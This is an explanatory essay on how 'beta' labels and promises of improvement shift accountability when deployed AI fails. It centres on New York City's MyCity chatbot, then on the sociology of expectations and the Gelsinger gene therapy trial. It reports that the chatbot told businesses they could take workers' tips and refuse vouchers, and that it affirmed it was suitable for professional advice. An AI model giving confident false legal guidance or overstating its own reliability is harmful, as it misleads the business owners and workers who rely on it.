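# How "early stage" labels and promises of improvement affect accountability when deployed AI fails

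## What it means to call a deployed system unfinished

Organisations that release artificial intelligence (AI) to the public often describe it as unfinished, calling it a beta, a pilot or a research preview. Google, for example, introduced its chatbot Bard in 2023 as an experiment. When such a system fails, the people behind it may point to the label, or promise a better version and future benefits. New York City's MyCity chatbot provides some of the plainest evidence on whether such statements change who has to explain a failure, repair it or pay for it. Between 2023 and 2026, officials defended the bot in nearly all of these ways, mostly to reporters, and the city's own auditors later checked some of their claims.

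### The MyCity chatbot

On 16 October 2023 Mayor Eric Adams launched a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, the city's portal for public services. Someone who wanted to open a restaurant could type a question instead of searching the website. The NYC Mayor's Office's press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on how to avoid violations and fines. Further down, it described the business site and its bot as "still in its beta phase", meaning a version that outside users try before the finished release. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Adams said at the launch event that people could trust the answers because the city had confined the bot to material it knew to be accurate, so users would get "the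 accurate and correct information". But the bot ran on a language model, a program that composes text by predicting it, which can produce a false sentence from accurate sources.

New York City's business chatbot often misstated the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, a follow-up written with its partner THE CITY, summarizes tests that two newsrooms published on 29 March 2024. The bot had said that businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The law forbids all three, with rare exceptions for the vouchers. Soon afterwards, the bot suggested to the Associated Press that an employer may legally fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The city first responded that the bot had already given thousands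 of people "timely, accurate answers" and that upgrades would continue, according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out 'dangerously inaccurate' information*.

The city left the bot online but rewrote the warning on its page. The earlier note had warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text, which was more prominent, called the bot "a beta product" and told visitors to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked whether the bot was suitable for professional business advice, the bot answered yes. On 2 April, Adams told a press conference that the city would fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2024).

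The bot never left beta. In March 2025 the city extended it from business questions to the content of 311, its information line for the general public. Nine months later, the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) described how auditors had asked the bot twice where a restaurant may put out its trash. The bot first replied that it had no information, and the second time it answered in detail. Officials told the auditors that there were no plans to move it out of beta testing. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reported that early in 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a note that its "beta test has ended".

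### Who built it, who ran it and who used it

The *developer* of an AI system builds it, and the *deployer* puts it to use. One organisation can do both, as New York City partly did with its chatbot. Matt Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, said at the launch that an internal team had led the work with outside partners, and that the chatbot's interface came from Microsoft and its partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A contractor, Nuvalence, worked on the tool with the city's Department of Small Business Services. The city was therefore both the deployer and one of several developers, which makes it harder to say who owed the public an explanation of any particular wrong answer.

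A *deployed system* is one whose outputs affect people outside its development team, whatever its label. The bot met that definition from its first day, because any business owner could act on its output. It is less clear how many did. In March 2025, Fraser spoke of serving "thousands of people daily". The NYC Comptroller obtained data from his office that show just over 2,200 questions in July and August that year, or about 36 a day.

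### Developmental and promissory framing

*Developmental framing* means describing a system already in use as unfinished, whether as a beta, a pilot, an experiment, or something still learning. Examples include the phrase "beta phase" in the launch release, the "beta product" notice of 2024, and the closing note of 2026. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, also used this framing when she replied to reporters at the April press conference, "It's a pilot. It's a pilot."

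*Promissory framing* justifies a technology's present state or cost by the benefits it is expected to bring later. "The best chatbot system on the globe" is promissory, and so was Lewis-Martin's other argument. She compared the bot to MapQuest, an early online map service that used to direct drivers right when they should have turned left but was now, she said, almost perfect. But many early products never improved, and the comparison doesn't help anyone tell whether the chatbot was one of them.

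Speakers often mix developmental and promissory claims. At the launch, a reporter asked why the city had released the bot in English when a quarter of New Yorkers are not proficient in it. Adams first made a developmental claim, that this was only the first phase. He then made a promissory one, that the bot would one day answer in many languages, just as the iPhone had gone from its first model to its thirteenth.

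Some of the city's statements fit neither description. "Trusted information" was a claim about the bot as it stood, and it invited people to rely on the answers. As late as March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner of small business services, told a panel that the bot had "garnered trust", while a co-founder of Nuvalence told the same audience to "expect some bumps". The city therefore gave a guarantee as well as the warning in the beta label, and in October 2023 both appeared in a single document.

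One can check a developmental statement immediately by finding out whether anyone is still testing and changing the system, but checking a promissory statement has to wait, indefinitely if it has no date. The city set one date in April 2024, when its Office of Technology and Innovation said it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week, according to the Reuters story *New York City defends AI chatbot*, published in Lincoln Daily News. Fraser, who led that office, said in an interview, City & State's *Matt Fraser still wants to expand MyCity and AI chatbot* (2025), that a patch had gone in after two weeks and that hallucinations (false answers that the model makes up) had since fallen "exponentially", but he gave no figures. The chatbot may well have improved, but the auditors were still getting inconsistent answers later that year.

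### Accountability and the duty to improve

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday usage, which applies the word to almost any kind of good conduct. In Bovens's definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens treats possible consequences as essential, because without them the actor is only volunteering information. Establishing whether accountability exists in a given case therefore means asking who answers, to whom, for what, and with what possible consequence.

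*An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the accountability relationship into three successive steps: giving reasons, debate, and consequences. On 2 April 2024, New York City's mayor and his advisers took reporters' questions about a chatbot that had told businesses to break the law, and one reporter objected that people could get in trouble for following its advice. The press conference reached the debate step but not consequences, and even the reasons were thin. Allen noted in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* that neither City Hall nor Microsoft had responded to questions about what was causing the errors.

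The officials also tried to change the reporters' role. Adams told them that finding faults was "exactly what we want done". Lewis-Martin complained that the newsrooms had simply written a story, when they could have brought the errors to the city, let its staff correct them and received public thanks. Her version makes journalists testers who report bugs to the developer, whereas Bovens treats them as a forum that can pass judgement. Describing a system as still in development makes this change of role easy, because everyone who uses a beta is in some sense testing it.

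*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to prevent harm or to improve a system in future. The city accepted this duty with little resistance. Adams conceded that the bot was "wrong in some areas" and said "we've got to fix it". Accountability concerns what has already happened. Correcting the answer about tips would not help a restaurant owner who had already followed the old one, or the waiters who had lost the money. An actor that owes an account is not necessarily at fault. It may have a good excuse, for instance that nobody could have foreseen the error, but the forum decides whether to accept that excuse after hearing the explanation.

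The comptroller's audit was a more demanding forum than the press conference because the auditors had access to internal data and time to run tests. The technology office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. Bovens observes that audit offices can usually expose problems and give advice but must leave enforcement to others. In New York, the consequence came from a new mayor looking for savings, after a member of his transition team had seen the press reports. Closing the bot stopped further wrong answers but gave no redress to anyone who had relied on the earlier ones.

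### What a label might change

A label such as "beta" might change four things that New Yorkers argued about: the standard of performance people expect, who bears the risk of an error, when the system should be judged, and what counts as an adequate response to a failure.

Officials told the auditors that the output of generative AI may not always be consistent. The auditors accepted that this may be true but still expected consistency from the bot, citing a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology under which AI systems should be reliable and consistent across circumstances. The two sides also disagreed about the bot's accuracy. The technology office put it above 95 per cent, while the auditors calculated that it would have ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 per cent in August 2025 if measured against every question asked. It is hard to judge the bot by either figure, because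 the word "beta" does not specify how many wrong answers are too many. The city has since been firmer with private companies. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that in October 2026 the city proposed a rule that would require companies' automated customer service to avoid irrelevant or incorrect responses and to offer customers a person to talk to.

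The disclaimer moved risk towards the user. Anyone who read "do not use its responses as legal or professional advice" and acted on an answer anyway could expect little sympathy. Yet the city had advertised the bot as a way to avoid fines, and a business owner who must verify each answer gains very little from it. Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade association for the city's restaurants and bars, told Allen that having to go back to his lawyers "defeats the purpose".

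The beta label may have had its greatest effect on timing. A pilot ordinarily ends, and someone then decides whether it succeeded. If it has no end date, every bad result can be treated as interim. This pilot ran for more than two years with no planned exit from beta, and the city widened its scope in the meantime.

Fraser recalled the demands to take the bot down and dismissed them, asking, "How about we fix it?" Adams, however, had granted that what a city learns from real use may justify removing a system altogether, though he did not say what sort of finding would be enough. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Offenhartz that letting users find the faults was "reckless and irresponsible". There were also options between repair and removal, such as suspending the bot's answers on employment and housing law until someone had checked them, or telling earlier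 users which answers had been wrong.

### Accurate statements and evasive ones

Adams was right that real use reveals faults that laboratory testing misses. The city collected feedback, changed the bot's answers and restricted the questions it would take, so "beta" was a fair description in the spring of 2024. The label was less fair by the end of 2025, when the updates continued but officials had no finished version in sight.

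But an accurate statement can still help someone avoid answering for harm. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits. One barrier, which she called "bugs", is the habit of avoiding responsibility by suggesting that software errors are unavoidable. Some errors probably are, but that doesn't mean nobody has to explain a particular error or remedy the damage.

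The accuracy of an "early stage" statement and its use need separate tests. Accuracy depends on who is still testing the system, against what criteria, and what result would end the test. The test of use is what happens after a failure, including whether the speaker offers the statement alongside an account of the harm or in place of one. When a reporter asked about illegal advice, Maria Torres-Springer, a deputy mayor, replied that the city had been clear from the beginning that this was a pilot, that a disclaimer warned against relying on it for legal advice, that updates were on the way, and that users should send feedback. Her reply does well on accuracy but badly on use, because it did not address what would happen to a business owner who had already followed the advice. Conversely, a company could inaccurately keep calling a mature product a beta and still compensate everyone it harmed.

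### Three questions

The MyCity case mostly concerns accountability, or whether early-stage labels and promises of improvement change who has to explain, repair or pay when a deployed system fails. These statements may also weaken safety commitments, because a company that can call its system experimental may feel less bound by its promises to test it and add safeguards before release. They may affect forecasting too. People who keep hearing that today's faults are temporary may come to expect too much of future AI, or may stop believing the promises and expect too little.

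The case of one city's chatbot is not enough to answer these questions. But people excused a technology's current faults by pointing to its future long before chatbots existed, and the sociology of expectations has long studied how such statements attract money, coordinate people and create obligations.

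## How promises about technology create obligations and postpone judgement

The sociology of expectations grew out of the question of why engineers and companies develop some technologies and neglect others. In the early 1990s, the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente set out to study how hopes about the future guide these choices. At conferences and in interviews, he heard that people often worked on a technology because others thought it promising and they were afraid of falling behind. He concluded that new technologies begin with a promise, whereas the standard view was that engineers find a problem and then solve it. If so, a statement about the future has effects as soon as people believe it, whether or not it turns out to be true.

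### From promise to requirement

Van Lente called the process a *promise-requirement cycle*, and his 1998 study of membrane technology with Arie Rip shows how it works. Engineers use membranes, thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back, to filter liquids and gases. The idea that this work formed a single field with a great future was at first mostly rhetoric.

The cycle starts when someone makes a promise, which at first commits nobody to anything. The promise gains acceptance when other people begin to act on it, which they can do without first examining the technical case. The membrane researchers wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got, and many talked of missing the boat. As more firms and governments took the field seriously, they put it on their agendas. Money became available, and competitors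 felt they had to respond.

Funders, users and regulators then turn what researchers offered as a possibility into a requirement, by setting specific tasks and checking progress on them. When results arrive, the people behind the promise strengthen, qualify or withdraw it, and the cycle begins again. The gap between promise and performance does not always narrow with each round.

This process can sustain a promise with little technical evidence. In the membrane case, each participant treated the others' efforts as proof that the field was real. One person told van Lente that membrane technology must be worth taking into account because somebody from a university, van Lente himself, was now describing its history.

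The cycle creates only a duty to pursue the technology, which falls on funders and competitors as well as on whoever made the promise. This responsibility is forward-looking, and nothing in the cycle makes anyone answer for harm done along the way. For instance, when New York's mayor promised a better chatbot, he committed his staff to further updates but not to any redress for earlier errors.

### Protected space

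Supporters of a technology still in development ask others to postpone some of the tests that an established technology must pass. Scholars of expectations call this shelter a *protected space*. In one of van Lente's cases, a research project at the chemical company Akzo, expectations about the result shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

There is a good reason for such shelter. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, points out that a new technology has to compete with older ones before anyone has made the many adaptations it needs, and that a demand for quick returns would stifle it. Technologies also improve with use, because people learn to work with them, production becomes cheaper and other products are made to fit them. Poor early performance is therefore weak evidence about what a technology will eventually do.

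But this argument leaves open who should bear the losses in the meantime. A company that pays for a failed laboratory project loses its own money, but when an organisation releases an unfinished AI system to the public, the same protection covers a product whose errors affect other people. Joly shares this worry, and describes the constant pursuit of novelty as "transforming society into a laboratory". A developer could ask investors to wait for profits without asking users to put up with false answers, but a label such as "experimental" tends to conflate the two requests.

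Support for one technology can also hold back its rivals. Joly argues that in agricultural research, the commitment to genetically modified (GM) crops locked out ecological farming methods that might have had wide benefits. Postponing judgement may therefore weaken it, because by the time evidence about the favoured technology arrives, critics who want to withdraw it may have no developed alternative to propose. Judging early also has a drawback, since an option that nobody backs cannot develop, and Joly concedes that there is no ready-made rule for when to choose.

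### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, drew a curve of uncertainty about a technology against distance from the research. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the technical knowledge, lower among those slightly further away who use or promote the technology, and higher again among outsiders who distrust it or prefer a rival. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to fear it. Researchers know about the awkward test results and judgement calls behind a published accuracy figure, whereas a programme manager may only see the figure. The outsiders included people like Barry Goldwater, a US presidential candidate in 1964, who had long been sceptical of missiles and made their accuracy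 a campaign issue.

The MyCity chatbot is a small example, because the contractor's co-founder spoke about it more cautiously than the city's commissioner did. One exchange is weak evidence, and a contractor may have commercial reasons to keep expectations low. Still, the trough would explain how an organisation can make an overconfident promise without anyone lying. The official who speaks to the public believes the claim, and the engineer who could have qualified it isn't present. A forum that wants a proper explanation of a failure would then have to question the engineers as well as the officials.

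Research on climate models casts doubt on two assumptions behind the curve: that the producers of a technology are the best judges of its accuracy, and that producers can be distinguished from users. The same people may build and use a climate model. Both assumptions are also doubtful for AI companies, many of which build a model, rely on it in their own work and sell it to others. Their engineers may know more than anyone about its faults and still have a stake in its success.

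### How promoters justify a promise

Joly asks how a belief about the future gains enough support to direct large amounts of money. He calls his subject the economics of techno-scientific promises because promises influence investment and research as well as opinion. He draws mainly on biotechnology and nanotechnology, and argues that a promise must be both legitimate and credible.

Promoters make a promise legitimate by attaching it to an urgent problem that everyone recognises. In 2004, for example, a senior US commerce official argued that nanotechnology might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see, and that trying to halt it would therefore be unethical. This argument puts the burden on critics to justify their opposition. Joly gives a sharper example from France, where people accused opponents of GM crops of holding up treatment for children with cystic fibrosis, because one of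 the crops was a maize engineered to produce a digestive enzyme. Until it emerged that there were ways to do without the GM plants, critics had to answer for a treatment that the promoters had not yet delivered.

To be credible, a promise about technology first needs support from specialists. Promoters can make it more credible by presenting progress as a law of nature. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The trend lasted because people kept paying for it and working on it, but the word "law" suggests that it would have happened anyway. A company that describes its product's faults as temporary can similarly make improvement seem more certain without saying how it will fix them.

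Joly thinks that broad promises mostly escape testing, because a particular therapy can fail a trial but no single trial can refute the claim that biotechnology will transform medicine. Even so, the failure of gene therapy led scholars and the US Food and Drug Administration to reappraise the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

Joly also warns that public officials who promote a promise confuse their roles, because they are supposed to protect the public if something goes wrong. New York's mayor had both roles when he had to decide whether to keep his own chatbot online.

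### Promissory organisations

Large software systems are hard to assess before buying, so many companies pay for advice from industry analysts, specialised firms that sell forecasts, rankings of suppliers and judgements about which kinds of product are on the rise. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) call these firms *promissory organisations* and argue that they shape technology and innovation. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Pollock and Williams report that the industry grew from a handful of mostly North American firms in the 1970s to several hundred firms in a $6 billion industry, with the US company Gartner as the clear leader.

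These analyst firms look a little like the forums that accountability requires. They question suppliers, follow formal methods with internal review, and publish rankings that can lose a supplier business. Sceptics object that analysts are not always independent of the companies they assess, but buyers still use the rankings. Even fully independent analysts would be serving clients who want to know which product to buy and when. Someone who loses a benefit payment or gets bad legal advice because of the product isn't a client, so a supplier could rank well while treating that person badly.

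### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced the company's most famous product in 1995, a chart of how expectations about a new technology change over time. In the first phase, the technology trigger, a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product. Success stories then raise hopes to the peak of inflated expectations, although many projects are already failing. Interest falls into the trough of disillusionment as experiments disappoint and some suppliers give up. On the slope of enlightenment, people begin to understand what the technology is good for, and improved versions appear. On the plateau of productivity, mainstream users adopt it.

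The evidence that technologies generally follow Gartner's hype cycle is poor. A review of Gartner's charts since 2000 found that few technologies moved through an identifiable cycle, and that the charts mostly missed the important ones early on. In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Many others became common without these swings. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never recovered. Even when expectations recover, the recovery may come from social processes and be weak evidence that the technology has matured.

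Promoters can nevertheless use the curve to excuse failure, since it presents disappointment as a normal stage on the way to success. Joly says that it "naturalizes" disillusionment, so that nobody has to answer for the promises that fed the hype. If a technology has disappointed people for ten years, a supporter can always say that it is still in the trough. The Economist's figures suggest that a technology in the trough is somewhat more likely to stay there than to climb out, so anyone who expects it to recover needs evidence about that technology, not just the shape of the curve.

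Suppliers can use the chart to explain away a failure, but it can also make buyers more cautious. *Hype cycles of the digital economy*, a study of the chart as a commercial product, describes how it helps technology investors decide whether to adopt early or wait until a technology's prospects are clearer. A buyer who reads "peak of inflated expectations" as a warning may refuse to sign a contract and so avoid a failure.

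### Two opposite predictions

This theory predicts that promises postpone judgement. If people accept that a system is still improving, they will see a failure as a step towards the goal and think it too early to demand consequences. Evidence of whether the promise was kept often arrives only after the audience has moved on to another technology. By then, the person who made the promise may have changed jobs.

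Promises might instead increase accountability. Once a company has promised how well its system will work, critics can quote the promise rather than argue about how well the system ought to work. Research on start-ups has found that founders become bound by the stories they tell to raise money, because investors later expect the promised results. During the dot-com crash, many firms had to revise their stories after missing their milestones.

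Whether a promise increases accountability or postpones judgement should depend on the promise itself and on who can enforce it. Postponement is more likely when the promise is broad and undated, when there is no agreed measure of success, when only the developer reports on progress, and when the people harmed by failures are scattered and don't know about one another. A promise should increase accountability when it is specific and on the record, and when some forum can obtain the evidence and impose a penalty. Customers who can easily leave may be enough, as may a funder who spent money because of the promise and wants it back.

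New York City made both kinds of promise about its chatbot. No auditor could test the mayor's boast about the world's best chatbot. His technology office also forecast fewer wrong answers by a set date, and an auditor could have tested that by asking the chatbot the same questions before and after. The city and the auditor might still have disagreed about how large an improvement the office had promised.

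Both predictions can come true at once for different audiences. A company that misses a sales target may have to explain itself to shareholders within weeks, while it tells an injured user that the product is still improving. They can also come true one after the other, if a long period of patience ends in harsh judgement. Anyone who wants to test the theory therefore has to decide beforehand which forum to watch and for how long, because otherwise a supporter of either prediction can explain any outcome. The useful observation is whether the forum responds to a missed promise by citing it and imposing some consequence, or by accepting a new date.

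Researchers sometimes describe companies as moving from a "regime of hope" to a "regime of truth". A young company with nothing on the market depends on people's hopes for it, but once it has products and sales, people expect results. Generative AI fits this sequence poorly, because a chatbot can have many paying users while its developer still asks people to judge it by what the next version will do.

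### Hype about AI

Much of the early research on expectations looked at the start of an innovation, when promoters need money and have little to show. Later research on the digital economy finds that hype continues after products reach the market and that people manage it deliberately. Advisers who prepare software companies for meetings with industry analysts warn them against phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors", because experienced analysts think less of anyone who uses them. The same research argues that people are held accountable for hype more than is commonly assumed. Buyers can now compare suppliers' claims through rankings, ratings and certifications, and a start-up that relies on endorsements and press coverage eventually needs evidence.

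This supports the prediction that promises increase accountability, but mainly to buyers and investors. Government promises may work differently. Governments describe a future in their national AI strategies and then spend heavily to bring it about, which makes that future more likely but also harder to abandon if the results disappoint.

The strongest recent argument that promises postpone judgement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that ordinary hype is short-lived because a product soon arrives and people can see whether it works, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Such a promise is almost impossible to check in the present, so it can keep attracting money for much longer.

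The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype about AGI. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Uncertainty about the definition and the date matters most for accountability. If nobody has agreed what would count as AGI, a company can't clearly fail to build it. And if promoters describe AGI as both imminent and far away, they can call for urgent investment now and still explain later why it hasn't arrived. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that they avoid short-term accountability this way.

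The paper's own examples are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 (two thousand days) or 2038 (five thousand). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, which no outcome could contradict. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030, and in 2011 his co-founder Shane Legg had put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent. People can hold the speakers to these dates once they settle what AGI means. A single fifty-fifty forecast is compatible with either result, though, so a fair assessment of any forecaster needs a longer record.

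A company can also define a promised technology for a business partner but not for the public. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits. The paper treats this as a sign that the case for AGI rests on financial speculation. The definition also gave Microsoft a figure it could check, while the public had OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

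The argument may not apply far beyond these examples, because the paper is theoretical and relies on selected statements by prominent people. Readers can't tell from such statements whether a speaker is vague on purpose or doesn't know, and a wide range of dates may be the most honest answer available. The paper also describes AGI as almost entirely speculative and not technically feasible, even though it cites researchers who argued in 2023 that language models already qualified as AGI. Progress since then has made the paper's position much harder to defend, but its point about accountability doesn't depend on that position. Even if AGI arrives soon, a promise with no agreed test leaves people without a standard to enforce in the meantime.

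Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings of catastrophe, like promises about technology, draw attention to an imagined future and away from present harms. That may sometimes be true, but a developer who says publicly that its technology could be extremely dangerous also gives legislators a reason to demand safeguards.

### Limits of the theory

Most of this research consists of case studies, which can trace how a promise moved from a speech to a budget but can't show how often that happens. Scholars also tend to pick technologies that became famous successes or failures. They mostly leave out promises that people quietly kept or dropped, and without those cases it is hard to say whether promises usually postpone judgement.

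It is also difficult to establish whether promises cause a technology to grow. Membrane technology grew after people promised that it would, but it may have been a good idea that would have found support anyway. Much of the evidence comes from what promoters said, and it is easy to assume that a confident statement had the effect its speaker wanted.

Few of these studies measure accountability directly, which is their most serious gap for questions about AI failures. They record money raised, research programmes started and expectations revised, but seldom whether anyone demanded an explanation after a failure, whether the promise made that demand easier to resist, or whether the injured person received anything. Researchers also know far more about technologies before they reach the market than about products in daily use. Studies that return to a technology after its promises were supposed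 to be fulfilled come closer to measuring accountability, because they can compare what people once expected with how they later account for the result. One example is Nik Brown and Mike Michael's work on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people.

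## What happened to responsibility in biotechnology and nanotechnology

In the early 1990s, transplant researchers hoped to use pig hearts and kidneys to make up for the shortage of human organs. Adding human genes to the pigs seemed likely to stop a patient's immune system from destroying the new organ, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Some years later, when most of that hope had gone, Brown and Michael asked people in and around the field how they remembered that period (*A Sociology of Expectations*, 2003).

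The study drew on documents going back two decades or more, focus groups with members of the public, and in-depth interviews with researchers, surgeons and policymakers who had worked on xenotransplantation. It doesn't report how many people took part, and the interviewers invited people to apply a ready-made story of early promise followed by disappointment to newer technologies. The study therefore can't show how common any view was, but it does show how people in one field used their memory of a failed promise.

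Brown and Michael introduce two terms. *Retrospecting prospects* means recalling what people once expected of a technology. *Prospecting retrospects* means using that memory now to support a new promise or cast doubt on it.

The interviewees' recollections mostly agreed. A government regulator said that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner" once researchers could overcome the first violent immune reaction. The regulator's committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone was thinking about whole organs rather than cells for treating the brain. The promise of whole-organ transplants had therefore influenced who sat on the committee meant to judge it.

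A kidney surgeon and a biotechnology researcher in Edinburgh disagreed about whether stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue and had become the new hope, would repeat the problems of pig-to-human transplants. The surgeon blamed the earlier optimism about transplants partly on one prominent scientist, though he admitted he was speaking with hindsight. He expected stem cells to progress quickly because they did not go "against basic biology", as he thought putting a pig's kidney into a person did. The researcher predicted that stem cells would meet the same obstacles, since scientists still had to hype their work to raise money.

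In the surgeon's account, people were naive about pigs but know better now, so the new technology deserves a fresh start. When the old failure is described this way, no one has to explain why the forecast was wrong or who bore the consequences. Not every such account is an excuse. The surgeon gave a biological reason for thinking that stem cells were different, and other scientists could check it. But the Edinburgh researcher pointed out that the pressure to attract funding had not changed, which is a good reason to doubt any claim that a field has simply matured.

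Brown and Michael also notice that people reason in a circle about early stages, taking high hopes as a sign that a technology is young and then explaining the high hopes by its youth. Anyone who calls a system "early stage" therefore needs a measure of its maturity other than high hopes, such as which tests it has passed.

### Who paid for failed promises

Scientists who start companies can profit from a rising share price long before they have a treatment. Brown and Michael argue that if the treatment fails, investors, patients and policymakers usually bear the loss, while the entrepreneurs move on to the next field.

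Some of the losses fell on animals. Hopes for pig organ transplants helped to justify experiments on monkeys and baboons that were among the most severe British law allowed. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) reports that one member of the regulatory body told the researchers that people had underplayed the harm to the animals and "grossly overestimated" the benefits. The drug company Novartis then abruptly withdrew its funding from Imutran, the British firm doing this work, just as leaked reports alleged that negative findings had stayed hidden. Iceland's government encouraged citizens to buy shares in deCODE, a company that planned to use the population's genetic data, and the shares later lost more than 90% of their value.

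In January 2000 PE Corporation, the parent of the genome company Celera, attached to a press release a list of reasons why its forecasts might not come true, beginning with "early stage of operations". US securities law offers companies some protection if they give investors such warnings. Brown observes that the warning appeared below the main story, so the company could raise hopes in the story while limiting its liability. Patients who read about a breakthrough in the newspaper usually got no such warning, and one person with Parkinson's disease suggested that researchers wait to tell the general public until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

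### What gene therapy had promised

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, and in the 1990s its supporters spoke of one-time cures for inherited disorders. By June 1995 a federal committee had approved 106 trials, and 597 people had taken part in gene transfer experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and its director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel to assess the investment. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors for "overselling" results, and recommended more basic research and more restraint in public.

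Some people in the industry objected to the tone of the NIH panel's report (Kathryn Brown, *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*). But three and a half years later, Varmus told a meeting of gene therapists that the field had responded with more basic research and more restraint in sharing data (Strickland, BioWorld Today). This was also a prospecting retrospect, because it placed the hype in the past. A volunteer in a gene therapy trial died within months of his remarks.

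### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. He controlled it with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors gave volunteers a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) recounts that the trial tested safety and was not meant to improve the volunteers' own health. The researchers hoped it would lead to a treatment for babies with the severe form. Gelsinger was the 18th person to receive the virus, and he died four days later, on 17 September.

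Gelsinger had agreed to take part in an experiment, so the experimental label did not deceive him. The problem was what the consent form left out. In its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told James Wilson, the trial's sponsor and director of the university's gene therapy institute, that the form should have covered several known dangers. Monkeys had developed a life-threatening clotting disorder after high doses of the virus or related ones. Most earlier volunteers had suffered chills, nausea and vomiting, and some had shown severe liver reactions. Wilson acknowledged in his reply that the researchers should have amended the form.

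In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) uses internal university documents to show how the form had changed. Federal reviewers saw an earlier version that disclosed that monkeys had died. The version Gelsinger received omitted the deaths and suggested several times that gene therapy for his disorder might help. Even the field's name may have encouraged that hope because, as the National Academies point out, research ethics generally reserves the word "therapy" for treatments proved safe and effective.

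The researchers had also written a stopping rule that required them to halt the study if a single volunteer developed a toxicity of grade III (severe) or higher. According to the FDA, two volunteers developed liver reactions of that grade and the researchers continued the study. They also enrolled people whom their own criteria should have excluded. On 9 August 1999, less than six weeks before Gelsinger's death, they told the university's ethics committee in their annual report that "all participants have remained well".

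James Wilson held shares in Genovo, a company that stood to gain if the research succeeded. The Wall Street Journal later valued the shares at $13.5 million, although he said he made much less. This conflict of interest makes it harder to accept that the researchers should have been the main judges of whether the trial was safe enough to continue, although, as R. F. Wilson acknowledges, a conflict of interest doesn't prove that money affected anyone's judgement.

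### Who answered, and for what

The FDA stopped the trial after Gelsinger's death, and in January 2000 it suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials (Halim, *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*). A Senate subcommittee held hearings. Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within weeks for an undisclosed sum.

The federal government did not settle its own case until February 2005. According to the Justice Department's announcement, reproduced in University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), the University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay the government $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where another of the researchers worked, agreed to pay $514,622. James Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and he and two colleagues had to accept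 retraining and supervision. None of them admitted the allegations, and they maintained that they had acted lawfully. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, Jesse's father calls the doctors' penalties a slap on the wrist and notes that the government brought no criminal charges.

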